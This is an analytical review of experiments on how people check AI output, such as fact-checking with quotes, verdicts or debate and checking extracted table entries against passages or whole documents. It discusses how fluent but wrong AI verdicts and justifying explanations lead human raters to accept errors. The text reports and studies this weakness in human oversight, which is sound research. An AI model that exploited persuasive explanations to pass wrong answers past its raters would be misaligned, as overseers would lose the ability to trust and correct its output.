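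The team planned to look for over-reliance from the start. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results to share, Sophie Bridgers explained that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate when it is wrong. Verdicts, cited evidence and debate might differ in how helpful and how leading they are.

Raters with search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters (p = .023). No other form of help produced a significant gain. Accuracy was lowest with debate, at 64.9%, but not significantly lower than for unaided raters.

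One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided baseline as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from 6 points to 4. This is probably a misprint, because the appendix gives 67.3% several times, and the separate accuracies for sentences the model got right and wrong average out to about 67.3% too.

A more serious reason for doubt is that the researchers compared nine forms of help with the baseline and report no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction would require a p-value below .0056. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison producing a p-value of .023 or lower could be as high as one in five. Each group also made only about 1,200 judgments on the hard sentences, so a 6-point effect was close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

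### When the model is right and when it is wrong

The value of quotes becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the model's own verdict was correct.

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

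The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Quotes raised accuracy by 8 points where the model was right (p = .009) and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further where the model was right, but where it was wrong, these raters were about 16 points less accurate than unaided raters (p < .001) and did worse than chance. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance.

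Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts to the quotes therefore raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If these rates held for other sentences, the addition would make raters more accurate wherever the model was right more than about 74% of the time. The model was right on only 60.5% of the 280 hard sentences, so raters were more accurate with quotes alone. It was right on 87.7% of the whole collection, and Jain and colleagues note that some other forms of help did beat quotes on sentences where the model was more confident. But when people rated the whole collection, no form of help made them more accurate than the model. A team that has such a model and doesn't want to review its confident verdicts has little use for raters on those sentences, with or without quotes.

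The researchers don't give separate results for accurate and inaccurate sentences. Part of the 6-point gain could therefore come from a change in how readily raters called a sentence accurate, rather than from an improvement in telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

### Time, bonuses and practice

All nine forms of help made raters slower. The ten groups averaged 14.2 ratings per hour, or just over four minutes per sentence. Raters who saw only the search results took longest, and those with quotes were also slower than those with some other forms of help. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters visited the linked pages more often to understand the evidence. If so, the quotes led to more research. The raters also had no reason to hurry, because they were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity. Raters who are paid per item might use the same quotes to finish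 sooner.

When raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, those with quotes were right 72.4% of the time and unaided raters 68.9%, not a significant difference (p = .348). Pooling the comparisons with and without the bonus gives an average gain of nearly 5 points, about as statistically significant as the original result (p ≈ .02). The bonus experiment therefore weakly supports a benefit from quotes, although its quote group worked a week later than its unaided group, which may have affected the comparison.

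The bonus slowed raters down without significantly raising their overall accuracy. It did make unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the model got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%; p = .049). Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, and did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

Practice improved raters' accuracy more than pay did. By a third wave of experiments, the pool of raters had done many such tasks, some of them for other teams, and their unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, a larger gain than quotes had produced. In this wave, quotes did not significantly improve accuracy, and the model's full output with confidence scores lowered it to 70.0% (p = .004). The margin of error was about 4 points either way, so quotes may still have helped a little. The main text gives p = .647 for comparing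 quotes with no help, but according to the appendix, that value comes from a somewhat larger set of sentences.

Practice may also explain most of the advantage of quotes in the study's best overall result. When the model judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters judged the rest, accuracy on the whole collection was 91.3% with quotes and 89.3% with unaided raters. However, the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the ratings with quotes came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the third wave, when both groups were practiced, the combination reached 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without them.

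In the same later round, individual raters with quotes were right 75.1% of the time on the hard sentences, and their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. If five raters with this accuracy made entirely independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Raters who saw the same quotes evidently shared some mistakes but still made many different ones, so collecting several ratings per sentence remained worthwhile.

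### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT explanations

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific, in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims from a pool of 200, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to make up statements meant to fool other people. The researchers kept only claims that take at least two separate Wikipedia sentences to verify. They discouraged participants from searching the web, so people in the unaided group had to rely on memory and guesswork.

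One group saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant. The paragraphs averaged 188 words, far longer than the quotes in the DeepMind study. The interface showed the first in full and the others on request, and highlighted words that also appeared in the claim. Another group saw a verdict with a short explanation, which ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) wrote after reading the same ten paragraphs. The verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

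Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw passages and 74% for those who also saw an explanation. The difference between passages and explanations was not significant. The 14-point gain from passages is more than twice the gain from quotes in the DeepMind study, but much of that difference may be because the unaided participants here worked from memory.

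As in the DeepMind study, the averages are similar, but the results differ greatly between claims the model got right and claims it got wrong.

| What the participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with no help, close to the 16 points in the DeepMind study. By the same calculation as before, explanations produce higher accuracy than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold was similar in the DeepMind data (74%), even though the claims, models and evidence were different. It also helps explain why the overall results differed. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, slightly above the threshold, and its explanations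 did about as well as the passages. The DeepMind model was right 60.5% of the time on the hard sentences, well below the threshold, and quotes did better than reasoning and verdicts.

Participants who saw explanations for both sides avoided most of the over-reliance but lost much of the benefit that a single explanation gave when it was right. They had to decide which side to believe, and ChatGPT could write fluent arguments for false claims. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. The explanation in favor repeated this ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. The explanation against correctly put him fifth, but some participants believed the wrong one. Similarly, the debate condition in the DeepMind study caused no significant over-reliance but did not help when the model was right.

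People shown passages and an explanation together took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people shown passages alone. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with passages alone. This suggests that a wrong explanation can mislead people even when they can see the source text, but the sample is too small to be sure. Each participant judged only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, so the 54% for passages has a margin of error of about 13 points. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call the experiment small-scale for this reason.

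### Why the studies differ on speed

Explanations seemed to save time in the 2023 experiment, where participants took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. But in the DeepMind study, every form of help added time, including the model's reasoning and verdicts.

Si and colleagues compared explanations with passages, while Jain and colleagues compared each form of help with no help. Si's participants were supposed to use only what was on the screen, so their time depended largely on how much there was to read. An explanation was one short paragraph. Ten paragraphs of passages contain about 1,900 words, which would take most adults well over five minutes to read, so people who spent 2.5 minutes must have skipped or skimmed most of the paragraphs. Jain's raters could do their own research in every condition, so the model's output gave them more to read.

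In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025), 200 crowd workers rated political statements on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Everyone saw a list of search results with snippets. When they clicked on a result, half of the workers saw the full web page and the other half saw an AI-written summary of it. Individual workers in both groups chose the same level as professional fact-checkers 31% of the time, but those with summaries worked significantly faster.

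A quote should therefore save time when raters can read it instead of a longer text, as the judges did in Parrish and colleagues' story experiment. It is less likely to save time when raters feel obliged to research the claim anyway. A manager who wants faster fact-checking would also have to tell raters when they can rely on a quote without searching further.

### Do quotes inform while verdicts lead?

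In Jain and colleagues' explanation of their results, raters who see search results or quotes have to think about the evidence and draw their own conclusion, while raters who see a verdict are tempted to adopt it. Quotes can then help when the model is right without doing harm when it is wrong.

Participants' reasons in the 2023 experiment partly support this. When participants saw only an explanation and judged the claim correctly even though the explanation was wrong, their most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that made it true. When participants also saw passages, 64% of such correct judgments relied on the passages. The source text thus gave people a way to catch errors even when the model made no obvious mistake.

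Later experiments partly support this finding. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. But the links led to outside pages, which most participants didn't open, so this is only indirect evidence about quotes. In the document-checking study by Irons and colleagues, AI explanations also made raters more willing to accept answers.

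Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such effect of explanations when the evidence was one click away. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants used a wrong verdict 39.5% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. These differences were not significant. Explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

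These results suggest that the AI's verdict matters more than its reasoning, but the experiment can't measure the verdict's influence because every participant saw one. The pilot sessions show that this influence also depends on the task. The first three people, who were asked only whether claims were true and had no time limit, concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a five-minute limit.

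The DeepMind results separate the effects of quotes and verdicts less clearly than the explanation implies. On sentences the model got wrong, showing a verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy by roughly 9 points (p = .042). Accuracy was also roughly 4 to 8 points lower in three other groups, which saw either a verdict alone or the model's reasoning without a verdict. None of these three drops was significant, but the largest came close, at about p = .054. Reasoning may influence raters almost as much as a verdict does, since a summary stating that "multiple sources confirm" a claim makes the conclusion clear.

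The evidence that quotes are harmless is also imprecise. The 2.5-point gain where the model was wrong has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the data are compatible with a 5-point loss.

A larger problem, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge, is that the quotes may have been sound even where the model's verdict was wrong, which weakens their measure of over-reliance.

Data from the 2023 experiment suggest that this happens often. For 163 of the 200 claims, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed to reach the right answer. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 80.4% of these claims and for 67.6% of the other 37. Of its 44 wrong verdicts, 32 (73%) were on claims for which the passages had complete evidence. The passages were thus mostly adequate where the explanations were wrong, which helps explain why the passages did less harm than the explanations. Where the passages lacked part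 of the evidence, participants who relied on them were considerably less accurate.

A direct test would group claims by the quality of their quotes, instead of by the correctness of a verdict that raters never saw, or would deliberately attach misleading quotes to some claims. Selective quotes can mislead: in the reading experiment by Perez and colleagues, single sentences chosen to support wrong answers misled readers. Quotes can also make a verdict more persuasive. When Si and colleagues asked participants how they had made their judgments, they often said that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Some gave this reason even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

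## Checking extracted answers against passages or the whole document

Researchers, hospitals and law firms increasingly use AI to turn documents into tables. The AI fills in the same fields for every document, such as where a study took place and what it found, and a person checks the entries. This person knows which document each entry should match, unlike someone fact-checking claims on the open web, so a developer can show either the whole document or just the passages closest to the entry. Elicit, a commercial research tool, shows passages. Irons and colleagues tested both options in their 2026 experiment, and search researchers have compared excerpts with full texts since the 1990s.

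### Fifteen entries and three kinds of evidence

Irons and colleagues recruited 162 US adults on Prolific and assigned 54 to each of three groups. Each participant checked entries for three popular-science articles, with five fields per article: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding, and the recommended actions. A button beside each entry opened a side panel. Depending on the group, the panel contained the whole article as a searchable PDF, the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, or an explanation written by a language model. Participants judged each entry and rated how sure they were.

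The model that filled in the table had made no mistakes in these 15 entries, so every error that participants saw was planted. On average, 30% of entries were planted errors. One article was about protecting the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. The correct main finding was that nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and chicks per hen rose by 130%. In the wrong version, breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

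| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment, correct judgments only | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload, 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

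The groups differed significantly in time, acceptance, trust and workload, but not in accuracy or confidence. Participants given paragraphs took about 13 seconds (28%) less per judgment than those given the whole article. Participants with the whole article had to read it only once for five entries, so the saving might be larger for someone checking only one entry per document.

### How many errors each group caught

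Since the groups were about equally accurate but accepted very different numbers of entries, they must have made different kinds of mistakes. Accuracy and acceptance both depend on the share of right entries that participants accepted, *h*, and the share of wrong entries they accepted, *f*. With 30% of entries wrong:

acceptance = 0.7*h* + 0.3*f*

accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives:

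*f* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with the whole article, *f* is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.26, so these participants caught about 74% of the wrong entries. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following approximate values, which do not appear in the paper.

| Calculated from the published averages | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
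|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right entries accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries accepted, per 100 entries | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right entries rejected, per 100 entries | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The share of wrong entries caught would change by only about 2 points if 28% or 32% of the entries had been wrong instead of 30%. The estimates also fit the paper's significance tests. On wrong entries, the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the paragraph group. Together with the overall test (F = 37.37), these gaps imply that individual catch rates had a standard deviation of 20 to 31 points within each group, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong entries.

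The groups were about equally good at telling right entries from wrong ones, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to accept an entry. The group with explanations accepted nearly everything, including most of the errors, and was just as confident as the others. The group with paragraphs leaned slightly toward rejecting entries. It accepted significantly less than 70% of them, although 70% were right (p = .01).

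People may not catch more errors with paragraphs than with the whole article. Irons and colleagues report no test of that difference, and if individual catch rates varied as much as the calculation implies, a 7-point gap would have a p-value of nearly 0.2.

The best kind of evidence depends on what happens to the rejected entries. If a team deletes them, the finished table's error rate falls from 30% to about 11% with the article, 9% with paragraphs and 21% with explanations. But a team using paragraphs would delete 35 of every 100 entries, including 11 that were right.

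If only 10% of entries were wrong and participants behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 92% with explanations, 89% with the article and 84% with paragraphs. But participants given explanations would still miss 60% of the errors.

The instructions told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. The 40% therefore applies to explanations meant to defend the answer but presented as an independent check. A model asked to look for errors might help people catch more of them.

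The speed advantage of explanations may also be exaggerated, because the researchers timed only correct judgments. By the same calculation, about 85% of the correct judgments in the explanation group were acceptances, compared with 71% to 74% in the other groups. If people accept an entry faster than they reject one, this difference alone would make the explanation group look faster.

### Short answers and synthesized answers

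Irons and colleagues also compared two types of entry. The "simple" entries (location and technology) were short, single answers. The "synthesized" entries (threats, main finding and recommended actions) were lists or summaries.

On simple entries, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Synthesized entries were harder overall, and participants with the article were significantly more accurate on them than participants with explanations (p = .02). They were also more accurate than participants with paragraphs, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08). The explanation group accepted the most synthesized entries and the paragraph group the fewest, and all the differences in acceptance were significant.

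The capercaillie entries show why paragraphs might make people reject more answers. The correct list of threats includes predation by pine martens and other carnivores, changes in spring weather caused by climate change, and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. If the three paragraphs don't mention the weather, a careful participant can't confirm the list and may reject a right answer. The wrong version of the recommended actions includes restricting hunting permits and running a public education campaign. A participant who sees neither in the paragraphs may correctly reject the entry, but only someone who has read the whole article can be sure it doesn't recommend them.

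If raters rejected every answer the paragraphs didn't confirm, they would catch many errors but also reject some right answers, which is the pattern in the calculated rates. Irons and colleagues suggest the same explanation but describe it as speculation. Their interface offered only "correct" and "incorrect", so the data don't distinguish rejections that meant "this is wrong" from those that meant "I can't find this". A team that uses paragraphs could add a "can't tell" button and send those entries to someone with the full document.

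This part of the analysis was exploratory and covered only six simple and nine synthesized entries, so a single entry with badly chosen paragraphs could have affected the result considerably.

### Older experiments on relevance

Long before anyone checked AI answers, search researchers tested whether people could judge from an excerpt if a document was relevant to a topic. This is easier than checking whether an extracted detail is exactly right, so these experiments are useful mainly for showing how excerpts affected speed and which mistakes they caused.

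The largest early test was SUMMAC, which the US government ran in May 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that 51 professional information analysts took part. In the main relevance task, 21 of them judged newspaper texts of roughly 300 to 2,700 words. They saw either the full text or a summary by one of several competing programs, most of which copied passages from the text. Some summaries had no length limit and could be as short as 17% of the original, while others were limited to 10%. For comparison, the analysts also saw the first 10% of some texts.

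| | Full text | Summary, no length limit | Summary, 10% of text | First 10% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 58.9 seconds | 33.1 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 23.2 seconds |
| F-score | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Relevant documents recognized | 59% | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| Irrelevant documents wrongly accepted | 22% | 23% | 19% | 12% |

The F-score combines the share of relevant documents that the analysts recognized with the share of the documents they chose that were relevant. The percentages of relevant documents recognized are calculated from the published counts.

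Summaries with no length limit cut the time by 44%, and the small drop in F-score was not significant. Mani and colleagues conclude that the evaluation "established definitively" that summaries are very effective for this task. That conclusion is too strong. The evaluation could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, because each analyst judged only 20 full texts among 1,000 documents and a difference in F-score had to reach about 0.10 to be significant.

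The 10% summaries saved more time but made the analysts significantly less accurate. The analysts did even worse with the opening 10% of a text, so the choice of passages mattered as well as their length. Shorter texts didn't always save time. In a second task, analysts took 43 seconds to sort documents into categories with either the full text or a summary with no length limit. Only the 10% summaries were faster, at 25 seconds.

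Another experiment from 1998, reported in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, compared two kinds of excerpt. Tombros and Sanderson gave 20 people, mostly postgraduate students, five minutes per query to find relevant *Wall Street Journal* articles in a list of 50. Half the people saw up to five sentences from each article, chosen partly for the query words they contained. The others saw the title and the first few sentences. Both groups could open the full text.

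Participants who saw the selected sentences identified 66% of the relevant articles they examined, compared with 50% for those who saw the opening sentences. Of the articles they marked as relevant, 55% actually were, compared with 44%. They also examined slightly more articles in the time allowed, 22.6 instead of 20. Tombros and Sanderson later repeated the opening-sentences condition with as much text as the selected-sentences group had seen. Accuracy barely changed, but participants examined 23.2 articles. The choice of sentences therefore explains the gain in accuracy but not the small gain in speed.

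Later studies also found that judgments took much less time with summaries than with full documents. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, cite two of these studies. In Sanderson (1998), a judgment took 24 seconds with a summary and 61 with the full document. In Smucker and Jethani (2010), it took 15.5 seconds with a summary and 49 with the full document.

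*Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (Zhang, Abualsaud and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed of these experiments, and *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019) gives the full results. The 50 participants had an hour per topic to find as many relevant documents as they could in a collection of 1.8 million. A program that learned from their judgments chose each document and showed one paragraph from it. In one version, participants had to judge from the paragraph alone, while in another they could also open the full document.

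| | Paragraph only | Paragraph, with full document available |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 22.7 seconds | 56.8 seconds |
| Documents marked relevant in an hour | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Of these, confirmed by expert assessors | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| Share of all relevant documents found | 27% | 20% |
| Share of marked documents that were confirmed | 45% | 50% |

In the same hour, participants who saw only paragraphs found 60% more documents that were confirmed as relevant. A smaller share of the documents they marked was confirmed, but this may be because they worked faster and got further down the list, where relevant documents were rarer, rather than because paragraphs made their judgments worse. When Zhang compared equal numbers of marked documents from the start of each session, the shares confirmed were 52% and 53%.

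This result doesn't apply directly to checking a table. Someone searching for relevant documents loses little by misjudging one, because the program immediately offers another. But every entry in a table has to be right, so working faster doesn't make up for missing an error.

### Information outside the excerpt

Excerpts work well for judging relevance because one passage can be enough to show that a document is relevant. Zhang told participants to mark a document as relevant if any part of it was. Zhang and colleagues simulated sentence-by-sentence judging on four collections, where 97% to 100% of relevant documents contained at least one relevant sentence. If the program finds that sentence, the judge can accept the document without reading further. But an excerpt can't prove that a document is irrelevant, because the relevant sentence may be elsewhere in the document.

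The mistakes in these studies reflect this difference. In SUMMAC, analysts were less accurate with summaries mostly because they rejected relevant documents. Mani and colleagues infer that the summaries had left out relevant information. Smucker and Jethani's participants were also less likely to judge a document relevant from a summary than from its full text. In the 2026 experiment, the paragraph group also accepted fewer right answers than the group with the whole article. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Butcher and colleagues, in which people who extracted information using retrieved passages worked faster but missed more key details.

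An excerpt is most likely to be enough to check an answer that is a single fact stated in one place, such as a study's location. Checking a list may take several passages, and an omission is harder to detect because every item the AI listed may be correct. If an animal faces three threats and the AI lists only two, the answer will look complete beside a paragraph that discusses only those two.

A link to the full document would let raters look for what the excerpt leaves out, but the time saved would depend on how often they open it. In Tombros and Sanderson's experiment, participants who saw selected sentences opened only 1.3% of the articles. In Zhang's experiment, participants who could open the full document did so for 73% of their judgments. Those judgments took an average of 53 seconds, compared with 13 seconds when they relied on the paragraph, although the documents they opened may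 have been harder to judge. *A System for Efficient High-Recall Retrieval* (Abualsaud, Ghelani and colleagues, 2018) reports that most participants preferred the more flexible versions, which gave them this choice, even though they found more relevant documents with the restricted one.

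## How much to quote and how to mark it

A rating interface can give raters a link to the source, a paragraph, a sentence or just a phrase. A shorter excerpt is less to read but omits more of the surrounding text.

| What the rater gets | Reading it saves | Context it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a document | Searching for the right document | None, if the rater opens it |
| Paragraph | Searching within the document | Exceptions and further details elsewhere in the document |
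| Sentence | Reading the rest of the paragraph | Whom "she" or "the event" refers to, and facts spread over several sentences |
| Phrase | Finding the matching words in the sentence | Qualifiers such as "not" or "according to critics" |

A link leaves the whole source available, but it helps only raters who follow it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants did not. Irons and colleagues' raters were faster with retrieved paragraphs than with the whole article. Other experiments have tested shorter passages, different ways of marking them, and showing them one at a time.

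### Highlighted spans instead of whole documents

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that selects whole sentences or parts of sentences from the source documents before it writes anything. It then writes each sentence from a few of these spans and cites them. The paper compares this system with one that uses the same language model but cites entire documents. The two tasks were summarizing several news articles and answering a question at length from a set of documents.

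Six Mechanical Turk workers, selected from eleven candidates after a trial round, judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence. The interface showed the source documents with the cited spans highlighted, so raters could still read the surrounding text.

| | Summaries, whole documents cited | Summaries, spans cited | Answers, whole documents cited | Answers, spans cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
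| Cited text per sentence, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 844 | 75 | 2,153 | 48 |
| Time per check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Sentences judged fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Spans saved about 25 seconds per check in both tasks, although they made the cited text 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers. The raters with whole documents can't have read them in full, because nobody reads 2,153 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words, in 59 seconds. They were presumably already searching for the relevant lines, and a highlight saves only the search time. A designer who estimates the time saved from the number of words removed will therefore greatly overestimate it.

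Part of the time difference may have other causes. The two systems wrote different texts, so the sentences with span citations may have been easier to check. The researchers also paid $2 for an item with whole-document citations and $1 for one with span citations, which may have led raters to expect the whole-document items to take longer.

The last row of the table shows the raters' verdicts on the two systems, not their accuracy. Without reference labels, we can't tell whether short spans made these verdicts more or less correct. Raters took less time with short spans, but their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37 across both systems, so we have no evidence that the faster judgments were reliable.

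For summaries, raters found full support less often when the system cited spans. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that raters had marked as unsupported and found that about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or in the next one, so citing only a phrase left them out. The raters could have read further, but their task was to judge the citation.

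Extending each span to its full sentence is an easy fix. It raised the share of supported sentences, as scored by an automatic judge, from 72.8% to 75.0% for summaries and from 89.3% to 91.5% for answers. The gain was much larger for a smaller model trained to select spans, from 48.9% to 83.9% for summaries in one version. Some of these gains may only reflect how the judge handles ungrammatical fragments, and no raters compared the two lengths.

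### Links from single numbers

When the source is a table, a link can be as narrow as a single cell. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote basketball reports from match statistics. The model inserted a reference to the cell containing a player's score instead of typing the score, and software filled in the value. When a rater hovered over the number, a label showed which statistic it came from and the interface highlighted the cell. This saves a good deal of searching, because one game's data contain over 600 values on average.

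The researchers recruited 60 people on Prolific to check four reports each, two with these links and two without. Everyone had the full table. Each report had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, in which the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value was within 2 of the correct one. Participants earned a bonus for right answers.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
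| Time to reach a verdict | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The links saved about half a minute per report, or 20%. Participants were equally likely to identify errors with and without them. However, each condition had at most 120 judgments, so if accuracy was around 80%, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 points in either direction.

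The links made raters faster but did not measurably improve their accuracy. In an exit survey, 83% of respondents agreed that the links made the task easier, and 72% agreed that the links made them more confident in their answers.

In a practice example with a planted error, the report credits Stephen Curry with 38 points, but the table lists 37. Hovering over the 38 shows that it is actually his team's three-point shooting percentage. The software copies each linked number from its cell, so the two always match, and a rater who only compares them will miss the error. The instructions should therefore tell raters to read the cell's label and check what the number measures. Words that the model wrote itself, such as a claim that a team dominated the game, have no link and need checking in the ordinary way.

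How the links are made also matters. Three of the researchers checked 20 reports and found more than 99% of the model's references correct in context. A simpler program that searched the finished text for matching values linked only 35% to 46% correctly, because many cells in a basketball table contain the same small numbers. Adding phrase-level links afterwards by matching text could therefore send raters to the wrong place more often than the right one.

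### Highlighting the source or copying out an excerpt

Both of these interfaces kept the whole source on the screen and directed the rater's attention to part of it. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier study, from 2016, with a similar result. Crowd workers answered questions about privacy policies faster when relevant paragraphs were automatically highlighted, and their accuracy did not change.

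Separate excerpts have also saved time, but raters in the experiment by Irons and colleagues and in the SUMMAC evaluation rejected more when they saw only an excerpt. A highlight avoids this problem as long as raters read on when the marked text is insufficient, whereas raters with only an excerpt have to guess, reject or abstain. But an excerpt fits beside the claim on a small screen and works when raters aren't allowed to see the full document.

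These comparisons come from different tasks. A simple experiment that showed the same sentences once as highlights and once as an excerpt would settle the matter.

A badly placed highlight can steer a rater away from the decisive line, much as single misleading sentences did in the exam experiment by Perez and colleagues. Raters with the full source could find the contrary evidence, but the highlight saves them time because they don't look for it. A project can estimate this risk in a pilot by deliberately misplacing some highlights and comparing accuracy on those items with and without the highlights.

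### All the evidence at once or one sentence at a time

Some claims need several sentences of evidence. Suppose the claim is that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. One sentence in the source identifies it as an album by Forevermore, and another gives the band's origin as Indianapolis. Neither sentence alone is enough to check the claim. A system that selects a fixed set of sentences may omit one of them or include a third that only repeats the first.

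In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which GPT-4o ranked all the candidate sentences, choosing each one to add something to those already picked. The rater saw the top sentence and could click for more, one at a time, before marking the claim as supported or refuted, or answering "can't decide".

Five computer science students judged 100 claims, mostly based on Wikipedia. Each student judged 20 claims with ranked sentences and 20 others with a fixed selection made by a language model. Two different students judged each claim, one in each condition.

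| | Ranked, one at a time | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| "Can't decide" | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read per claim | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims on which the student read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

Almost all of the 20-point gain comes from fewer undecided cases. When students reached a verdict, they were right 99% of the time with ranked sentences and 96% with the fixed selection. They judged the evidence about equally well in both conditions, but the fixed selection often contained too little of it, and they couldn't ask for more. With ranking, they could work through the whole list. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting students see more sentences at least as much as the value of ranking them. A fixed selection with a link to the rest of the source might have done nearly as well.

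The reading figures for the fixed selection may also be too high. All its sentences appeared together, and Alt and colleagues counted every one as read, but the students may have skipped some. The study did not measure time, and clicking through sentences could take longer than scanning a short block of text.

The smallest sufficient set averaged 1.88 sentences per claim, so students read 0.60 sentences more than an ideal list would have required. Alt and colleagues suggest that they read on to be more certain, but much of the surplus may instead be due to the ranking. In automatic tests on 1,000 claims, the same method put a smallest sufficient set at the very top only 63% of the time, so readers would often have had to read past an unnecessary sentence. Students read more than necessary on only one claim in ten, which suggests that they usually recognized when they had enough. The researchers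 did not report how often students stopped too soon and were right anyway, for instance because they already knew the answer.

All these claims had sufficient evidence somewhere in the list, and the evidence didn't conflict. If no source supported or refuted a claim, a careful rater would have to click through the whole list, which averaged between 13 and 42 sentences in the three collections that supplied the claims. When sources conflict, as in the strawberry example from the DeepMind study, a rater who stopped after the government table would miss the lower figure in the berry article. Showing sentences one at a time therefore suits claims that a few facts can settle, but for disputed claims, raters need to see the evidence on both sides before they can stop.

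Five students are too few to show how other people would behave, and the 20-point gap depends on one particular selector.

### How citation length affects the model

Short citations may save raters time but make it harder for the model to cite well. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut long documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four language models answer 585 questions, citing the blocks by number. The models always received the whole document, so only the block size changed.

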